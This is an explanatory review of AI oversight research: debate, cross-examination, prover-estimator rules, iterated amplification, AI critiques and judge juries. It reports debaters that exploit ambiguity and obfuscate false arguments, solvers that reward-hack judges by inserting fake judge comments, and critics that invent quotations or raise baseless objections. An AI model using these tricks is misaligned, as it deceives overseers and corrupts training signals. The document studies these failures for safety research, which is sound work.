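Some debates go wrong because the judge can't tell exactly what a debater is claiming. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, encountered this in trials with human debaters, which they reported in 2020. The trials mostly used physics questions that Michael and colleagues describe as simple but counterintuitive. One asked what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

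Barnes and Christiano's team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Early debates without fixed rules were unreliable even when capable judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters avoided questions and exploited ambiguous wording. For example, "the displacement due to the iceberg" could include or exclude the air inside the ice, and a debater could switch meanings depending on the objection. Judges couldn't penalise every vague phrase, because honest debaters also had too little space to define all their terms.

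To see how the trick works, suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater says that three of them lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. It lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent disputes the first count, and 5 and 7 if the opponent disputes the second. Each count looks correct to a judge who sees only that part of the debate, but the debater has counted 5 twice.

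The team's repair was cross-examination. Each time a debater makes a statement, the organiser saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. If the copy replies that "between" includes both ends, the opponent can show that the two ranges overlap. If it replies that 5 belongs to only one range, one of the counts is wrong.

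Cross-examination takes little of the judge's time, because the questioning happens outside the main debate and the opponent quotes only the useful answers. In theory, it also extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose full arguments are exponentially long. Human debaters can't be copied, so the researchers proposed that questions go to a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. They thought cross-examination helped in practice, but they based this mainly on internal trials, not a controlled comparison.

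### A flaw that neither debater can find

Cross-examination makes a debater commit to one version of an argument, but the opponent still has to find the flaw in it. The OpenAI team found that a dishonest debater could often keep the opponent from finding it by splitting a false claim into many plausible steps. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was wrong. If the debater splits every claim in two for seven rounds, and the flaw is always equally likely to be in either half, the result is 128 steps, only one of which is false. An opponent who picks a step at random will nearly always pick a true one.

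These obfuscated arguments are dangerous because debate relies on showing the judge only a small part of the reasoning. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach an answer through short reasoning that only another AI system can follow, while the version a person could check is too long to write out. The debaters therefore have to choose which part the judge sees. UK AISI points out that the dishonest debater can use an easy strategy that leaves the honest one with a far harder problem.

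Factoring large numbers is a clear example. Fast tests can show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime without revealing any of its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the product of two large primes is itself prime. The smaller factor must be below the product's square root, so the debater splits the range up to the square root into two parts and claims that neither contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but finding out which would require progress on a problem hard enough to protect encrypted messages.

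The judge can't reject long arguments whenever an opponent says they must contain a mistake somewhere, because honest arguments can also be long and a dishonest opponent can make the same complaint about them.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes rules under which the opponent doesn't have to locate the flaw. The prover splits the question into parts and claims an answer to each. The opponent, called the estimator, states how likely each answer is to be right. The prover then chooses an estimate to dispute, and the debate continues on that part.

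Suppose a false conclusion depends on ten answers, one of them is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. An opponent who had to name the wrong answer would have to guess, and would fail nine times out of ten. An estimator can instead give each answer a 90% probability of being right. Those probabilities imply one mistake among the ten on average, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion.

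The prover can gain from disputing an estimate only if it has information the estimator lacks. In a simplified version of the rewards, a prover that disputes a 90% estimate as too low gains 0.1 if the answer is right and loses 0.9 if it is wrong. If 90% of answers are right and the prover picks one at random, its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The prover can obfuscate again at the next level, but with q parts the estimator's probability is then off by at most 1/q², or 1/100 with ten parts.

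The new rules are better at stopping false claims than at letting true ones win. An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates would not change the conclusion. A true claim may still fail if the only known argument for it is long and fragile. The guarantee is also mathematical and doesn't show that people can judge such debates well.

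Michael and colleagues suggest a simpler safeguard, letting judges report probabilities. A judge who can't follow the dispute can give each answer 50%, so the developer loses a label but avoids recording a false one. This works only if judges recognize when they can't follow, and the freelancers who grew more confident in wrong answers after 20 minutes of research did not recognize their confusion.

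### Letting the opponent overrule some human answers

Cross-examination and prover-estimator debate both narrow a dispute to a small question, but the person who answers it can still be wrong. UK AISI has proposed a protocol that assumes people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without assuming that anyone knows which ones.

One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob chooses a rule that selects at most a fraction ε of questions, and whenever the debate puts one of them to a person, he can replace the answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when her argument would survive any set of errors within that limit.

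In the earlier example of the report on 20 hospitals, Alice claims that they all counted falls consistently, which depends on 100 passages, five per hospital. Suppose a person has to interpret each passage, and Bob may overrule 3% of the answers, enough to discredit three hospitals. The claim that all 20 counted consistently would then fail, but a claim that at least 15 did would survive, because 17 remain. The protocol therefore pushes Alice towards conclusions that don't depend on any single human answer.

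Bob's rule would be far too long to write down, so UK AISI suggests using a saved copy of Bob in its place, as in cross-examination. For each question, the organiser asks the copy whether it rejects the human answer, then resets it. Testing the copy on a random sample of questions shows whether it rejects too many human answers. The copy would have to work out much of its strategy before the debate began, and UK AISI doesn't yet know how to avoid this.

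### Three per cent of which questions?

In the hospital example, ε was measured over the 100 questions in the debate. A developer could instead measure it over the questions people normally answer, where the error rate is easier to test. If experts checked 300 randomly chosen answers and found no mistakes, the developer could be about 95% confident that people are wrong less than 1% of the time.

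But trained debaters might steer towards strange questions that people rarely meet otherwise. People could be right on 99% of ordinary questions and wrong on every question they judge in the debate, if those questions all come from the remaining 1%. The assumption about ε would still be true, but we couldn't use it to tell whether the debate's verdict was right.

Bob's power to overrule answers doesn't solve this. If he can overrule a share ε of the answers to all ordinary questions, that allowance may cover the few that matter in one debate. He could then overrule every answer that supports Alice, even when her claim is true. A reader of the proposal made a similar objection using questions about whether a computer program ever stops. The answers relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of those about all possible programs, so Bob could overrule all of them.

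Measuring ε over the questions that debates actually produce limits Bob's power, and a developer can see those questions. But this approach only assumes that the human error rate on them is low. A test of that rate would also go out of date if further training led the debaters to ask different questions.

It is also unclear how to set ε when nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion in the discussion of the proposal is to compare ordinary judgements with those of expert teams who have much more time, but this would still miss mistakes the experts share. Another is to raise ε until the protocol starts to interfere with useful work, then lower it slightly. That would base ε on how much caution the developer can tolerate, regardless of the true error rate.

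### Would a more varied jury be harder to exploit?

Liu and colleagues told their models which tricks to use, but a debater trained against human judges could discover tricks that nobody had thought to ban. Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that debaters may learn to exploit human judges this way, and that diverse juries might help.

Adding more judges with the same weakness makes the problem worse. If each of 11 judges independently has a 58.6% chance of siding with the manipulated debater, the majority will too 72% of the time. A varied jury helps if its members fall for different tricks. Suppose each judge is normally right 70% of the time, but only 40% when a debater uses the one trick that works on that judge. The table shows how often a majority of three judges would be right.

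| Jury | No tricks | One effective trick | Three tricks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three judges share a weakness | 78.4% | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| Each judge has a different weakness | 78.4% | 65.8% | 35.2% |

A single trick does much less damage with a varied jury, so the debater gains less from learning it. This protection disappears if the debater learns to combine all three tricks in one speech without the judges noticing.

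Some evidence on varied juries comes from language models that compare the safety of chatbot answers. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that a jury of strong models, chosen so that their biases would offset each other, was much less sensitive to irrelevant features of an answer than individual models were. The jury was still swayed by apologetic wording and the order of the answers. All the jurors were models, so the result may not carry over to people.

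Choosing human jurors in this way would require knowing each person's weaknesses. A developer could show someone debates with a trick on one side or the other, as Liu and colleagues did, and count how often they pick the side with the trick. Each person would have to judge about 260 debates for the developer to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8.6-point shift. Recruiting people with different backgrounds would be far cheaper, but they may still fall for the same tricks.

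## Does splitting a question into parts, or adding AI critiques, produce better labels?

A labeller can also get AI help without a debate between two systems trained to beat each other. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and a model answers them. With AI critiques, a model points out the faults in an answer before the labeller judges it.

### How iterated amplification works

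Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification for tasks that no single person can perform or judge, such as managing the security of a large computer network. The method is a loop:

1. A person splits a question into easier sub-questions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the sub-questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
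4. The developer trains the model to give that answer directly, without the person.
5. The loop starts again with the improved model.

With the 600-page report on falls in 20 hospitals, the model's answers are useless at first, so it can learn only from questions a person can answer alone, such as whether page 412 defines a fall the same way for both years. Once the model can answer those, a person can check whether hospital 14 counted falls consistently by asking the model about that hospital's five passages, and the model learns to answer questions about whole hospitals. The next rounds cover all 20 hospitals and then the report's conclusion. Nobody ever has to read the whole report. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict how the person would split questions and combine answers.

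*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version imitative amplification, because the model learns to imitate a person helped by the model. There is no answer key, so what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how people combine the sub-answers.

Christiano and colleagues expect that in many applications the person and the model would together produce training rewards instead of answers for the model being trained to copy. Preference labels would fit this version. With the ibuprofen pair, a labeller could ask whether the two drugs interact and whether the dose in answer B is safe, and then choose between the answers. But splitting the question wouldn't settle how cautious a chatbot should be.

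A debate follows one disputed branch of an argument, whereas amplification needs an answer to every part. The copies that answer the sub-questions have no side to defend, so they have less incentive to mislead, but no opponent is looking for their mistakes. If the copy that reads page 412 misses the change in definition, its error may carry through to the conclusion.

### How small errors add up

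Suppose a conclusion holds only if 50 sub-answers are all right, and each has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. Taking the majority of three independent answers to each sub-question cuts the error rate per sub-question to 0.12% and raises the chance that all 50 are right to 94%.

Extra votes help much less when some errors are shared. The last column of the table shows the results if everyone gets the same 1% of parts wrong and makes their other errors independently.

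| Answers per part | All errors independent | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 59.6% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 60.5% |

Adding votes cannot raise the last column above 60.5%, which is 0.99⁵⁰. As in debate, a conclusion is safer if it can tolerate some errors. If it still holds with up to three wrong sub-answers out of 50, one answer per sub-question is enough 98% of the time, provided the errors are independent.

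### From toy problems to whole novels

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five artificial problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned to solve them almost as quickly as it did when trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions and combine the answers, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written program did the splitting and combining, so the experiments didn't test whether people can do it.

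Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran trials to test whether people could solve a large problem together if each of them saw only a small part, an approach known as factored cognition. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) cited this work in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* and wrote that it was still an open question how far natural tasks can be split up.

Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged over 100,000 words. A program cut each book into sections. The model summarised the sections, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. At each level, labellers wrote their own summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries. These comparisons were preference labels used to train a reward model, which guided the reinforcement learning. Labellers judged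 a summary only against the text the model had been given, which above the lowest level was a set of earlier summaries. Having them read the entire book would have cost over 50 times as much per label.

Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and just over 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than the human ones. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating from one level to the next.

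Some errors came from the splitting itself. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model, which saw only that passage, wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. A labeller at the next level saw only the summary and could not tell it was wrong. Wu and colleagues also point out that a detail in a mystery novel may become important only at the end, and that resentment may build through moments too small to appear in any chapter's summary.

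The project showed that people can give useful preference labels on parts of a task that is too long to judge as a whole. It did not test whether splitting the task made the labels more accurate, because nobody compared them with labels from people who had read the books.

### Splitting questions for human raters

A more recent experiment, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), did measure accuracy, using 191 questions on which the model GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model split each question into about nine parts on average and answered every part. People then answered the parts where the model's confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined everything into a final answer.

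Compared with people working alone, accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on factual questions that require a web search, 25 points on questions about long stories, and 18 points on very hard academic questions. It fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science. These figures are rough because each of the four sets contributed only about 15 to 30 questions. Human judgement can't explain much of the gain on stories, since the model passed only 0.5% of the parts of those questions to people.

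Splitting the question into parts made no difference on three tests of whether people can spot deception. For example, when an AI system gave gardening advice in a conversation, GPT-5-mini produced sub-questions about gardening but none about whether the system was behaving suspiciously. Good answers to every sub-question therefore could not settle the original question. Shi and colleagues consider it an open problem to identify which tasks can be split without losing the purpose of the evaluation.

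None of the questions were about which of two answers people preferred. The result still matters for preference labels, because when a model splits "Which answer is better?" into parts, the choice of parts determines which considerations the labeller thinks about. If the parts cover only facts, the label may leave out tone and caution even though nobody decided to exclude them.

### When the sub-answers share an assumption

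Even if every sub-answer is sound, the person can combine them badly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at UK AISI, argues that this is a serious problem when the sub-answers have correlated uncertainties. Its example is a set of ten research papers, each giving some evidence that a new AI system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, they may all be misleading for the same reason.

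Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that the system is safe, and each of ten independent papers doubles the odds. Together, the papers multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which leaves a 0.1% chance of scheming. If there is a 20% chance that the papers' shared theory is wrong and they are worthless, the chance that the system is safe falls to 0.8 × 99.9% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 90%. The risk is then about 100 times higher, although no paper overstated its evidence.

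Correlation sometimes makes a conclusion more likely to be right. In the earlier example, where all 50 sub-answers had to be right, independent errors gave a 36% chance of success. If the errors always occurred together, the chance would be 98%. The person combining the answers needs to know which case applies, but can't tell from the sub-answers. In amplification, one model supplies all the sub-answers, so some correlation is almost certain.

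One possible reply is that the person could add a sub-question about whether the other answers share an assumption. This would catch two papers that use the same technique, but not an assumption that nobody has noticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that groups of results can depend on each other even when no two of them appear to.

The paper concedes that splitting a question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, though it is unclear how often that holds for safety research. One remedy it suggests is for developers to borrow methods from engineering safety cases, which map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Another is for an AI system to periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture what was learned. A second system would test these studies by trying to predict the original conclusions from them.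 People would then have fewer pieces of evidence to combine, but they would have to trust the condensed version.

### AI critiques for human labellers

AI critiques require less of the labeller, who still judges the whole answer but first sees a list of possible flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked people to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of short stories and articles. When labellers also saw up to eight critiques written by a model, they found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer.

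Labellers who see critiques may report more flaws simply because they accept bad objections. To check this, the researchers had writers produce summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without them. The writers considered 71% of the objections valid with critiques and 73% without them, so the share of false alarms hardly changed. But the number of false alarms rose from about 0.23 per summary to 0.39, because labellers made more objections overall.

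The critiques also made labellers stricter, lowering their average rating of model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. This wouldn't necessarily change a preference label, because lowering both answers' ratings equally doesn't change which one is preferred. Saunders and colleagues first tried a task in which labellers compared answers, but found it harder to work with. Their published results therefore show that critiques help people find flaws, but don't show that people then pick the better of two answers more often.

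They also found that a model can sometimes detect that an answer is flawed without being able to describe the flaw, and that the gap between detecting and describing did not clearly shrink in larger models. This limits how much critiques can help, because a labeller who sees only written critiques doesn't learn about flaws the model can't describe.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained LLM critics to find mistakes in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that labellers had rated "flawless". Most of that data came from tasks other than code, so this is direct evidence that critiques can correct existing labels on other tasks too.

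But the critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so the person helped mainly by filtering out false alarms.

A critic's false alarms matter more when real errors are rare. Suppose one answer in ten has a serious error, and a critic objects to 70% of the flawed answers and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 answers, it will object to seven flawed ones and 18 sound ones. A labeller who accepted every objection would be wrong about 18 of those 25 answers. When a labeller is comparing two answers, one false objection to the better one can be enough to reverse the label.

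A labeller can also reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason, and accuracy scores would not show this. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem with five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the invented language Lojban. Experts marked or described the errors in most of the flawed solutions, so researchers can check whether a critic has found the actual error. One set of coding examples contains arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify what is wrong with it. A critic that regularly makes this mistake may look reliable in tests and then fail on harder problems.

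### Evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind has studied how much of an AI assistant's work to show to human raters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who sees the assistant's answer and a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which would defeat the purpose of asking a person.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared how well human raters and an AI fact-checker with a search engine judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker only 60.5%. Using human labels for those sentences and AI labels for the rest raised overall accuracy to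 89.3%.

The researchers then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's report. On the 280 hard sentences, raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Only search results with selected quotations, shown without reasoning or a verdict, clearly improved accuracy, raising it to 73.3%.

Seeing the full report, with reasoning and verdicts, raised raters' accuracy to between 84% and 86% when the fact-checker was right. When it was wrong, these raters did significantly worse than raters without help, and the two effects cancelled out. Seeing only the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% without help to 79.3% when the fact-checker was right, and from 61.5% to 64.0% when it was wrong. One of these figures may be a mistake, because the two for raters without help imply an overall accuracy of about 67%, not 69.3%.

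Another group read two full reports arguing for opposite verdicts, much like a one-turn debate. These raters neither over-relied on the fact-checker nor benefited from it, and they were less accurate than the group that saw only evidence. Jain and colleagues note that they had not trained the model to argue both sides, and that raters had twice as much to read as in the next longest format, so many may have ignored the reports.

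In a further round, several raters labelled each hard sentence with the help of evidence. Combining their majority votes with the AI labels gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set, up from 89.3% with unaided raters. Practice may explain part of this gain, because people who had taken part before could join the new round. When the researchers later tested experienced raters without help, the combined labels were 90.3% accurate. By then, evidence made no detectable difference, and the full report with verdicts and confidence scores made raters less accurate.

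Fact-checking is only part of preference labelling. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers said the team chose fact-checking partly because the truth of a factual claim is arguably more objective than a judgement of preference or quality. That makes progress easier to measure, but results on fact-checking don't show whether the same help would improve a choice between two accurate answers.

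The gains were much smaller when Xu and colleagues tried a similar combination on a wider range of questions. The combination was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone, or about four more questions out of 952. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so choosing perfectly between them could have improved accuracy far more. But the model was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and on the deception tests its confidence predicted its mistakes no better than chance.

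Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the questions where the model was least confident, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's preferred answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

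For the ibuprofen pair, these results favour showing the labeller a passage from the drug's leaflet over telling her that answer A is better. If the assistant has found the wrong leaflet, she has a chance to notice.

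## Do labels from debates train better models?

Most experiments on debate and AI critiques measure how often a judge reaches the right verdict. Developers want to use those verdicts for training, but more accurate verdicts don't always train a better model. An experiment tests the judge on a fixed set of answers, while training shifts the model's answers towards whatever the judge accepts. The model can then earn more reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking.

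### How a rare mistake takes over

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, 39.9% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 0.1% are wrong but contain a trick that always fools the judge. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of ordinary wrong ones, so about 90% of its verdicts are right. In a crude version of training, each round discards the rejected answers, and the model then produces the three kinds of answer in the same proportions as the accepted ones.

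| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Answers with the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 75.6% | 24.4% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 98.4% |

The trick spreads because the judge sometimes rejects correct answers but never rejects the trick. If debate halved the judge's mistakes on ordinary answers, about 95% of its initial verdicts would be right, but the trick would still take over, after 125 rounds instead of 61. If debate instead exposed the trick half the time and changed nothing else, the judge's initial accuracy would hardly change, but the trick would die out. The less useful improvement would therefore score higher on a test of accuracy before training.

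In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured how quickly small language models exploit a judge. Wang trained two models on grade-school maths problems, rewarding them when a judge model accepted their solutions. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Wang tested 12 combinations of model and judge, none of which included a debate or a critic.

In all 11 combinations where Wang recorded this, the judges accepted more answers as training went on. But average accuracy on new problems didn't rise by more than four percentage points in any combination, and it collapsed with weak judges. In one case, accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge's acceptance rate rose from 62% to 100%. Most of the wrong answers that judges accepted were fluent solutions with a wrong step. In one, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and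 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Wang counted a judge as substantially fooled once its acceptance rate for wrong answers had risen 30% of the way from its original level to 100%. This took between 13 and 49 training steps on average, depending on the combination, or roughly 800 to 3,200 answers at 64 per step. Judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers before training were fooled less deeply, but judges of similar size from different developers varied widely.

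The models were very small, and Wang ran each combination only two to four times. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, but the smaller model showed no clear gain. The judge may therefore not be the only reason the smaller model's accuracy failed to rise.

### Better verdicts from one critique

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested whether debate could supply better training signals, but they did not train a model on them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, including maths, coding and questions about images. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all nine. But when the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

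Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser in consultancy choose which answer to defend. The judge was equally convinced whether the adviser chose the right answer or the wrong one, so training on these verdicts could reinforce the adviser's mistakes. Adding an opponent made the judge slightly less likely to accept a right choice but much less likely to accept a wrong one.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) looked more closely at when an opponent helps. One model wrote a solution and argued for it, and a second copy of that model, the critic, chose whether to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the first model.

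The researchers scored verdicts by macro-F1, which averages two F1 scores, one for spotting correct solutions and one for spotting wrong ones. The score for correct solutions is

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

where a is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, b the number of wrong ones it accepts, and c the number of correct ones it rejects. The score for wrong solutions swaps the roles of correct and wrong, and of accepting and rejecting. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 70%, but its F1 scores are 82% and 0%, so its macro-F1 is only 41%.

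The table shows how much debate raised macro-F1 compared with consultancy. The last two columns cover samples of the judge's correct verdicts and show how often the judge checked the solution for itself.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
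| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers used a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed. This is the right kind of improvement for training, because accepting a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

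In these three pairings, the critic was also better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage, and the judge checked less of the work after hearing from it, tending to summarise its opinion instead. Because the lack of advantage and the reduced checking occurred together, five pairings aren't enough to tell which matters more. The successful pairings also had the most capable models. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an updated account of the same project, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal give a simpler condition, which is that the judge must be above a certain level of ability.

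Rebuttals made no measurable difference. Judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of solutions whether they saw the full debate or only the opening statements. A developer who needs one label per answer could therefore pay for a single critique and skip the rest of the debate. The researchers caution that rebuttals might still help during training, which they did not test.

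### Training models to win debates

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on the hidden-story task from earlier experiments, in which debaters can quote a story that the judge can't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4 that they had trained further on human verdicts from those experiments. They had the debater, a much smaller Llama model, debate copies of itself and trained it to favour the speeches that left the judge more confident in its side.

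The judge was four percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate earlier transcripts. Arnesen and colleagues report that a 2023 attempt at Anthropic had not produced a significant gain. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before, while the trained adviser appeared to quote less and mostly repeated itself.

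Debate helped the judge mainly by giving it a second point of view, as in the later study of code and puzzles. The debaters' answers to each other added very little. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one adviser, 75% with two advisers who never saw each other's arguments, and 77% with a debate.

But this experiment measured how well the judge answered questions, not how well the trained model did. The researchers assigned each debater a side, so the model learned to defend either answer, and they didn't test whether it had become better at choosing the right one.

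### Training a model against its critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), by Kenton and other researchers at Google DeepMind, tested whether debate makes the trained model more accurate. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a model's verdicts in place of human labels. The researchers trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own.

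The model played both solver and critic. The solver wrote a solution, and the critic argued against it in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. Each role's reward was its share of the votes, so if six went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. Another run replaced the judge with an answer key to show what training could achieve with perfect verdicts.

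To detect reward hacking, the researchers tracked the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of these and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.69, and the solver's average reward is also 0.69. If later in training the judge accepts 69 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, the solver's average reward rises to 0.93 even though the number of correct answers is still 70, and the judge's MCC falls to 0.33.

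This is roughly what happened in the baseline. Reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. The solver learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of its solutions contained them when training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

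| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The difference of two percentage points is small. The reported 99.9% probability that debate is better is too high because the calculation treats answers to the same problem as independent. The researchers ran debate four times with different settings, the judge alone three times and the answer key once.

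The stable accuracy matters more than the higher peak. The researchers could identify the baseline's peak of 72.6% only because they had an answer key. A developer working on tasks without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training and could easily go well past the model's peak.

Two other ways of helping the judge failed. One was to ask the solver to number its steps. The other was to show the judge two solutions and ask which was better, as in a preference label. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster than it did the baseline judge, because the judge's choice depended partly on things other than correctness. This was a preliminary experiment on maths problems, but it suggests that comparisons are not necessarily harder to exploit than verdicts on single solutions.

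### When the critic exploits the judge

A critic that stops the solver from exploiting the judge can start exploiting the judge too. The *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* team reports in a blog post that, in preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. The team thinks a critic will normally learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts it. A word limit was enough in this case, but it could also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

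Even with the limit, the critic did not become honest. In most runs, it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it earned reward only for defeating them. Late in training, it rarely conceded. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped, while others were about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers were real or complex.

The team accepts some dishonesty from the critic because a developer would discard the critic after training and keep only the solver. The post compares the critic to a defence attorney who has to argue the case whether or not the client is guilty. But a critic can still harm the solver if it persuades the judge to reject correct answers as often as wrong ones.

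The solver can improve even when the critic argues unfairly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* mentions a concurrent experiment by another team, in which the critic learned to win with baseless objections and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver still became more accurate. This is possible because training depends largely on which of several answers earns more reward. If the judge's acceptance rate falls from 80% to 20% for correct answers and from 20% to 5% for wrong ones, correct answers still earn more on average. If the critic made the two rates equal, the reward would no longer favor correct answers.

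The Google DeepMind team also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then started inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver give a rebuttal made the judge more reliable, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and no rebuttal. With the standard judge, a rebuttal did not help in preliminary runs, which is consistent with the result on code and puzzles.

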